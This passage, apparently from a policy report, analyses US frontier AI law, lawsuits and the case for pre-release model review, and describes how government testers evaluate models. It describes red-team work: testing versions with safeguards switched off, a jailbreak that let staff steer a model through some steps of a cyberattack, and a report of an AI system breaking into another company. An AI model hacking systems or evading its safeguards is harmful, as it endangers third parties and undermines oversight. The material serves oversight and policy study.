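In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which never became law. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer could not have released such a model, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a disaster such as a mass-casualty attack. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have had a new Frontier Model Division reset the bill's computing threshold starting in 2027. Lawmakers removed the division before the final vote.

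Even SB 1047 would not have required anyone's approval before release. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to persuade a court that the developer was wrong. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a test based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built the report's findings into SB 53. Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 further before passing it. A later California State Assembly analysis lists changes that confined frameworks to large developers and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Brookings sees the law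 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. That is a fair reading, but in those categories regulators will get evidence only after the harm has occurred.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to giving officials advance knowledge of a model. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make companies report their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in red-team tests. This applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because the duty began during development, officials could have learned of a dangerous ability before launch, but the order gave them no power to delay a release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reporting.

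### Consumer protection and product liability

AI companies must also obey the laws that apply to every business. Authorities and injured people mostly use these laws after something has gone wrong, but they can sometimes act earlier.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertises a model as safer than it is may be deceiving customers. A practice can also be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before the injury happens, but it has to prove its case and does not approve models before release.

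The FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). It also planned to make top executives testify. The FTC can obtain far more information through such a subpoena than a transparency report provides. But it sent these after the incidents, and an investigation does not in itself restrict a model.

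State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts on the same day, alleging that ChatGPT encourages users to harm themselves and others. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young people and would keep adding safeguards.

Florida has tried to use consumer law to restrict models that have not been built yet. The state's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 under Florida's unfair-practices statute and common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters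 that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards.

The pause followed a consumer-protection motion, though the timing doesn't prove that the motion caused it. None of the three frontier statutes would have let an official order a pause.

Under product liability law, an injured person can sue a manufacturer for a defective design or for failing to warn of a danger, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful before launch. Explore New Jersey's *Former New Jersey Attorney General Matt Platkin Takes OpenAI to Court* describes one of many lawsuits that try to apply these rules to chatbots. Courts have not settled how far the rules apply to software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company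 Character.AI, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design.

Liability is much less promising for the disasters that frontier laws address. Someone whose hospital shut down after a cyberattack would have to show that a particular model made a difference, and the developer would blame the attacker. New York's Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Damages from a large enough disaster could also exceed what any company can pay, which weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters.

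### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the complaint relies on past cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes very badly.

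The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff shows that a practice is unlawful by pointing to another law that the business has broken, and can ask the court to stop the practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the complaint calls unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

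No statute forbids the first two by name, so the plaintiffs argue more broadly that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California can mean endangering public health or interfering with the use of property. Their case looks strongest on hacking, where they can cite events such as OpenAI's system breaking into another AI company in July. Even on hacking, a judge could order better containment and leave the rest of the companies' development alone.

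The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property themselves. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat, a kind of loss California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna.

The companies will probably reply that California already considered catastrophic risk and chose disclosure when it passed SB 53. The plaintiffs have a decent answer, because SB 53 provides that its duties add to those in other laws. A judge may still be reluctant to impose a broader ban by injunction than the one the governor vetoed in 2024. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

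### What no statute supplies

For a developer about to release a frontier model in the United States, the statutes leave out the following.

- A duty to notify the government before release. SB 53 asks for a report on the developer's website, which may appear at the moment of launch. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use might reveal an unreleased model, but the developer need not mention a launch date. New York and Illinois require a filing about the company, with no listed requirement to describe its next model.
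- A duty to pass, or even submit to, an official test. Large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk and summarise the results, but they choose the tests. They must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, and the statutes set no minimum. None of the three gives CAISI or a state agency a right of access.
- A safety standard. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define which risks a developer must consider and do not make any level of risk unlawful. New York repealed its ban on unreasonable risk, and California's governor vetoed a similar one. What remains is each company's own framework, which the company can change.
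- A power to hold a release. The remedy for a bad report or a broken framework is a civil penalty, which only the state attorney general can seek. SB 53 does provide for injunctions, but they protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Anyone who wants to stop a launch has to go to court under general law, as Florida and the nonprofits have done.
- An appeal. With no official decision on release, the statutes have no procedure for challenging one. New York and Illinois guarantee a hearing before their agencies fine a company over its filing, which is no help to a developer that officials have informally asked to wait, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-5.6.

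## The argument for examining models before release, premise by premise

In the United States, no statute requires developers to get permission before launching a frontier model. People who want to change that mostly rely on the same argument. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave an early version, suggesting licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published by Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, gives a firmer version. It calls for the government to require vetting of every frontier model and to keep any that fail off the market.

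The argument has six premises:

1. Some frontier models could cause severe harm if anyone could use them.
2. Releasing a model is costly or impossible to undo.
3. Developers do not bear the full cost of that harm, and they compete on speed.
4. An outside examination can detect the danger in time.
5. Remedies that begin after release come too late.
6. The harm avoided is greater than the cost of delay.

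Anyone who accepts all six premises should want mandatory review. Someone who rejects only the third could still want governments to examine models that developers volunteer, and several critics of mandatory review take roughly that position.

### Premise 1: some models could cause severe harm

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues worried that future models could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, enable catastrophic cyberattacks or evade human control. They accepted that the models then in use did not seem to have such abilities.

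The best evidence since then concerns hacking, and much of it comes from Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), the model completed a simulated network takeover for UK AISI that would take people about 20 hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees the model as a turning point. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks transparency laws made sense then, but he wants binding tests now that the cyber risk has arrived.

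There is less evidence on biology. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework published with the essay, warns that models released without safeguards could make biological weapons substantially easier to develop, but this is still a prediction. Sexton concedes that catastrophic impacts of any kind were "still theoretical" in August 2026, although the abilities were real.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that new abilities lead so directly to harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download one. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own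 systems than attackers do. A biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill that a chatbot cannot supply.

The fuzzer comparison is useful but incomplete. A fuzzer only finds flaws, whereas Mythos Preview can also exploit them and carry an attack through many stages. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, such as when 15-year-olds could for a while bring down leading shopping sites. This time, they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. So the premise looks sound for cyberattacks and plausible for biology, but nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are.

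### Premise 2: release is hard to undo

This is close to a fact for open weights, as Meta found with LLaMA. Anderljung and colleagues add that abilities spread even when weights do not. At the time, other developers commonly matched or improved on a new result within one or two years. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on answers from another OpenAI model. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one.

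A developer can, however, withdraw a hosted model after release. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how government action took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. The developer switched them off within hours. If "irreversible" means that nobody can withdraw the model, the premise that release is irreversible is false for most commercial releases.

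The premise that release cannot be undone is more convincing as a claim about consequences. Withdrawing a model does not retrieve stolen hospital records or make an attacker forget a flaw that the model found. How much this matters depends on how much damage users can do before anyone notices, which could be very little for a hosted model under close monitoring.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite conclusion from the spread of abilities. Nuclear non-proliferation depends on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, and AI has no comparable bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available abilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability scarce would therefore have to restrict open weights and then API access, and Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of review to specify where they would stop.

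A delay of a few months can still be valuable if somebody uses the time. Security researchers often keep a newly discovered flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest similar caution with dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, because they think voluntary evaluations before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare. Both sides accept that holding a model back only gains time, but they disagree about how much freedom is worth giving up for it.

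### Premise 3: developers do not bear the full cost

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. A developer earns money from a launch, while the cost of a resulting cyberattack falls largely on a hospital or bank that may never have used the model. Lawsuits are unlikely to make the developer pay much of that cost. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore take too little care.

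Competition makes this worse, as some competitors say themselves. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it becomes necessary. Companies would have less reason to ask for this help if they could easily slow down alone. However, the statement was about the pace of development, not examination before release. Established companies can also benefit from rules that burden newcomers.

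Ball and Frazier think reputation already provides much of the incentive to submit models for testing. Leading developers give CAISI their models voluntarily, and none would want it reported that it had skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

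These pressures are real, as Anthropic showed when it gave up general sales of Mythos Preview. But concern for reputation restrains developers most when they have a reputation to protect and when people can trace a harm to a particular model. Sexton worries that developers can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever they like, and that they are most likely to do so when a rival is about to overtake them. Even Amodei, who has more reason than most to believe in the race to the top, calls the race to the bottom "very real". The premise requires only that developers take less care than the people at risk would want them to, which can be true even if no developer is reckless.

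### Premise 4: an outside examination can find the danger in time

Outsiders can get the access they need. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reported that CAISI had done more than 40 model assessments, including some of unreleased models. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so testers could see what the underlying model was able to do.

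Developers often know what a model can do weeks or months before the people who will have to defend against it, and early access also narrows that gap. Ball and Frazier propose that CAISI test models two or three weeks before launch and pass any warnings to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps others secure their networks. That agency could then pay for technical help for state and local governments and private organisations. On this view, testing can be worthwhile even if it does not delay the launch.

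Anderljung and colleagues themselves give some of the best reasons for doubt. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test them all. Users also improve models after release, for example by connecting them to search engines or retraining them on specialist data. Early users of language models found that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. The paper quotes Amodei as saying that some of a model's abilities emerge only after a million people have used it. A longer examination would not fully solve this, because a few dozen testers cannot match the ingenuity of a million users.

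In his essay, Amodei acknowledges a related objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He responds by proposing that qualified outside testers look for four specific dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three.

Narrowing the search makes it more manageable but leaves out dangers that nobody thought to list. Tests also miss some of the dangers they are designed to find. This premise is defensible if it claims only that a competent examiner will catch some dangerous models that the developer would have released. How many the examiner needs to catch depends on the drawbacks in premise 6.

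### Premise 5: remedies after release come too late

A fine or lawsuit can make the next developer more careful, but it does not undo an attack. Regulators also lose leverage once a product is on sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, is significantly less able to act after a drug reaches the market. Before approval, a drug company has a strong reason to cooperate because it can't sell the drug without the agency's consent. Large technology companies, by contrast, can often treat a fine as a routine expense.

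Fable 5 is a partial counterexample, since it shows that a remedy after release can be quick. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the US government acted three days after the launch, and Anthropic had disabled the model for everyone by midnight. But officials acted because a third party happened to report a jailbreak, and the order also cut off people who were using the model for defence. R Street quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and called the government's response an "own goal". The same jailbreak technique worked on other public models, which stayed available.

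R Street takes this as a reason to distrust government control over releases. It is at least as good a reason to examine models earlier, when officials could have compared models and discussed a specific repair before customers depended on the product. One episode isn't enough to show which conclusion is right, especially since there is no public evidence that the jailbreak caused serious harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather prepare society to withstand attacks from any source, an approach they call resilience. It includes helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own systems, paying people who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, made resilience the main response to catastrophic AI risk. Resilience has a large advantage over review because it still works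 when the attacker uses a stolen or foreign model.

A government can both review models before release and build resilience, and Anthropic's framework recommends doing both. Resilience takes time to build because many organisations have to act and find the money, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little so far. Until that changes, a review can warn the least prepared organisations, though the warning will be useless if they have no staff to act on it.

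### Medicines, aircraft and cars

Supporters of review often point out that governments already check other dangerous products. Sexton cites cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Amodei prefers an approach like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. AI Central, a newsletter, reported in May 2026 that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had compared a proposed federal review to drug approval. These regimes differ more than the comparisons suggest.

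| Product | What the US authority checks before sale | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| New medicine | Trial evidence that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use | 7 to 8 years, including trials |
| New airliner | The design, against detailed safety rules, with analysis and flight tests | 5 to 9 years |
| New car model | No safety approval; the maker certifies that it meets federal standards | None |

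Cars are a poor example for Sexton's case. American regulators test some car models after they go on sale and can order recalls, but unlike the European Union, they do not approve a car's safety in advance. The American system combines mandatory standards with later enforcement, which is closer to what critics of AI licensing would accept.

Aviation is a better precedent, and flying is extremely safe. But approval can fail even when standards are detailed and the regulator has years to apply them. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded the aircraft in March 2019.

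The FDA aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about ten months. That is a more relevant comparison for a government test of a finished model than the seven or eight years Amodei gives for medicines in both America and Europe. His figure makes drug approval sound unworkable for AI, but most of that time goes on clinical trials. Sexton admits the FDA can still take years, and cites a sunscreen ingredient it approved in June 2026, long after people in Europe and Asia had begun using it.

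Two studies looked closely at whether the FDA's approach would suit AI, and they disagree about where to apply it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, compared general-purpose models to Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category, which includes pacemakers. It concluded that the models are at least as complex and potentially as dangerous, and recommended an approval gate for the models themselves, with the developer responsible for proving safety.

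The AI Now Institute thought FDA-style review would work best on particular applications, where an examiner can define what safe and effective mean. A hospital tool that prioritises patients, for example, has a known purpose and a group of people to test it on. For the underlying model, AI Now warned that identifying every possible harm in advance might be intractable, and suggested that the way financial regulators handle systemic risk could be a better guide.

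AI Now's objection is strong against a general certificate of safety but weaker against a search for a few severe dangers. An examiner can test whether a model helps people break into networks without first listing everything else the model might do. This favours reviewing the model itself for catastrophic misuse and checking sensitive applications separately.

Even that narrower review would differ from drug approval in several ways. A drug's active ingredient usually stays the same for decades, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. A regulator would have to decide which updates count as a new model and which need only a quick check. There is also no agreed standard for an acceptable model. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, and AI Now argues that an AI regulator should likewise ask for evidence of benefit. A reviewer who looks only for danger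 has no basis for deciding when a useful but risky model should be released.

The argument for review is in one respect stronger for AI than for medicines, because a model's risks can fall on people who never agreed to them, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Patients take most of the risk of a drug themselves and can expect to benefit from it.

Drug regulation also produced knowledge that companies had little reason to seek on their own. AI Now credits the approval requirement with making them invest in learning how their products worked, and a pre-release review could make AI developers do the same. But it could also reproduce the FDA's problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and help the largest ones. AI Now cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, an arrangement that can make a regulator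 too responsive to the companies it regulates.

### Premise 6: the harm avoided exceeds the cost of delay

R Street reports that the White House dropped a planned 90-day review window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China. The final executive order of June 2026 set a 30-day window for a voluntary process.

Delaying a release by a month deprives customers only of the new model's advantage over the old one, which they can keep using in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, examined a similar wait for research inside AI companies. In the forecasting model they used, waiting 60 days before putting new models to work on AI research delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep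 using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Their result concerns internal research and depends on the forecasting model, but the same logic applies to customers waiting for a release.

A count of days leaves out some drawbacks. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, published by the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) argues that checkpoints tend to expand. China's registration system began as a light requirement and became a licensing regime. A government that controls access to the market could also demand political concessions. The following example omits these possibilities because they are hard to quantify.

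**All the numbers in this example are invented.** A developer has finished its own tests and wants to launch a model.

- The chance that the model is dangerous anyway is 2%.
- The review detects 70% of dangerous models.
- It raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones.
- A dangerous model causes $100 billion of harm if released. If the review catches it, the developer fixes it and the harm does not occur.
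- Each month of delay costs society $0.5 billion.
- The review takes one month. An alarm, true or false, adds three more.

Without a review, the expected harm is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. The review prevents 70% of that, saving $1.4 billion on average.

The first month of delay costs $0.5 billion for every model. The chance of an alarm is 1.4% from dangerous models plus 9.8% from harmless ones, or 11.2% in total. Each alarm costs a further $1.5 billion, which adds an average of about $0.17 billion per model. The review therefore costs about $0.67 billion per model and has a net benefit of roughly $0.73 billion.

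In general, with *p* for the chance of danger, *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate, *H* for the harm and *C* for the cost of a month's delay, the review pays when

*p × d × H > C × (1 + 3 × [p × d + (1 − p) × f])*

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others alone, gives these limits:

| Input | Invented value | The review stops paying when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 2% | below about 0.9% |
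| Detection rate | 70% | below about 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | above about 60% |
| Harm from a dangerous model | $100 billion | below about $48 billion |
| Cost of a month's delay | $0.5 billion | above about $1.05 billion |

The result depends more on the expected harm, meaning the chance of danger multiplied by its size, than on the quality of the test. A test that catches only four dangerous models in ten would still save more than the review costs, and a perfect test would increase the estimated savings by less than half. But reasonable people can disagree about the expected harm by a factor of a hundred or more. If a dangerous model causes only $1 billion of damage, the figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, the review costs almost 50 times what it saves. If it could start a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the review saves more than it costs even when the chance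 of danger is about 1 in 11,000.

There is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate these figures. Much of the disagreement over a 30-day review is therefore about premise 1, even when people argue about red tape or the quality of the tests.

False alarms barely affect the total, but they could make the review very unpopular. With these numbers, seven of every eight alarms concern harmless models, so an agency could do its job well and still spend most of its enforcement effort delaying them.

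The example also favors the review by assuming that detecting a danger eliminates it. If an equally capable open-weight model appears a few months later, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, attackers may use that instead. If holding the model back prevents only half the harm, the saving falls to $0.7 billion and the review barely breaks even. For a hosted model, the government could also prevent some of the harm by halting the model after launch, so only the rest should count as a benefit of the review. The benefit is greatest for open weights, which nobody can recall, provided that defenders use the extra time.

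Defenders are also the people most likely to be harmed by the delay. If they could use the new model to prevent $1 billion of cyberattack damage a month, again an invented figure, each month's delay would cost $1.5 billion. The review would then cost about $2 billion in total, well above the $1.4 billion it saves. A limited preview that preserved 80% of the defensive benefit would cut the cost to about $0.94 billion, and the review would again save more than it cost.

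Anthropic used Project Glasswing to give selected defenders this kind of head start, and Sexton's proposal would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. But the invented 80% figure is optimistic if the preview goes mainly to large technology companies and banks. The schools, hospitals and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about would need staff or outside help to benefit much from early access.

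## What testing before release can and cannot show

The 70% detection rate in the last example was invented, and nobody has published the data needed to estimate a real one. But government testers have published a fair amount about how they work. One of the most detailed recent accounts is about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5.

### How a test works

The developer and the testers must first agree on which version of the model to test. Measuring a model's abilities requires a version with its safeguards weakened or switched off, because a refusal doesn't show what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards kept sending their requests to a weaker model.

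CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can often avoid this problem because developers give it less protected versions of their models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI tested abilities and safeguards separately. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it measured hacking ability on early checkpoints of Mythos 5 (copies saved during training) and attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

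Testers also need information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company had given the two institutes by then: versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, the design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, the exact rules on forbidden content, and live scores from the classifiers. The scores are particularly useful because they let a tester tell whether a change of wording came closer to getting through, while an ordinary attacker sees only that a request failed.

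Time is scarcer. UK AISI's published findings on Fable 5's safeguards come from a few hours of work plus about two more days, and the institute called them interim results from a "compressed testing window". Developers now release models so often that long tests are hard to fit in. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at about 170 days in 2023 and 49 days in 2026, so a 30-day test would now take up most of the gap.

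To measure hacking ability, UK AISI uses short expert-level tasks and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords. In a cyber range, the model starts inside the network and has to carry out a series of break-ins to reach an objective, such as stealing certain data.

Mythos 5 completed a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It reached step 21 of 23 in Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, and no model has got further. Mythos 5 failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them, but drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems.

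Developers also run their own tests. Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built a test that gives a model 50 types of crash in an old version of Firefox and asks it to turn one into a working attack. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when Fable 5's safeguards activate, succeeded in 8.8%, and this gap is the main reason the safeguards matter.

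Weapons are harder to test for because testers cannot ask volunteers to build one. Instead, they rely on question sets and on uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. These methods are still unsettled. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first from its partnership with CAISI (which has recently appeared as CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A month later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on draft guidance for uplift studies.

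UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards by trying to break them with automated attacks, manual attacks and probing by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a cyberattack, but not reliably through a whole one.

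Government testers had more success against earlier safeguards. In its 2025 account, Anthropic credited them with finding several universal jailbreaks, one of which led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. This is good evidence that outside testing can make a model safer before release, even when the testers cannot delay the release.

### Who sees the results

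Testers share their findings with the developer, and in the United States other agencies may see them too. Evaluators from across government can take part in CAISI's tests, including in classified settings, and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees much less. UK AISI's findings on Fable 5 appeared in Anthropic's system card. The public learned of CAISI's verdict second-hand, when Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no figures from those tests, so outsiders cannot judge what the phrase means.

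CAISI used to publish more, but in June 2026 officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to allow as much publication as possible. He pointed to CAISI's public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses decide what to avoid. Officials have reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed description of a jailbreak is useful to attackers. But UK AISI described how far it got with Fable 5 without publishing instructions that attackers could follow.

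The rules for testing have also been kept secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

### CAISI, UK AISI and the order of testing

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that both were still in effect (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

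The agreements cover testing both before and after release. CAISI's more than 40 evaluations include both kinds, but NIST did not give separate counts. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out that the agreements are voluntary and give CAISI no power to demand a model or block a release.

CAISI also has little money. IFP, a think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that it needs at least $84 million a year to carry out the AI readiness tasks the administration has given it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of CAISI that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up.

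Congress has been considering much less. The House science committee advanced a bill in June to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop reported that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that a House procedural rule kept the figure at $20 million. It also found that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

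Britain's better-funded institute depends on American companies for access to their models. In 2024 the British and American institutes ran a joint test, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* presented the results. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said one reason was that "they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got access.

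Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. The institute could still test the model later, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that it missed the chance to influence the safeguards before launch. That is a real loss because its staff had quickly made progress against Fable 5.

The dispute may have been short. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story published on 12 October, cites a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. If the report is right, developers can again share models with Britain first, but the episode showed that one government can keep new models out of another's testing programme just by asking.

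### Private evaluators

Developers also hire or invite private testers. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks, tested Mythos 5's ability to do AI research. The results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was well below the level of the company's human engineers.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

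Evaluators who work inside a company for months can learn things that a two-day test cannot reveal, such as how staff use a model before launch. But if the company has the right to redact, it can limit what the public learns from their work. When METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research that November, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

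The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for resting entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. This is overstated, because UK AISI also runs tests at its own discretion, though companies still decide whether to give it access.

A government tester can have a different independence problem. Under the executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency helps set a classified threshold for hacking ability and also decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider able to catch mistakes. It proposes outside assessment by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would take longer, and time is already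 short.

### What a model did and what it could do

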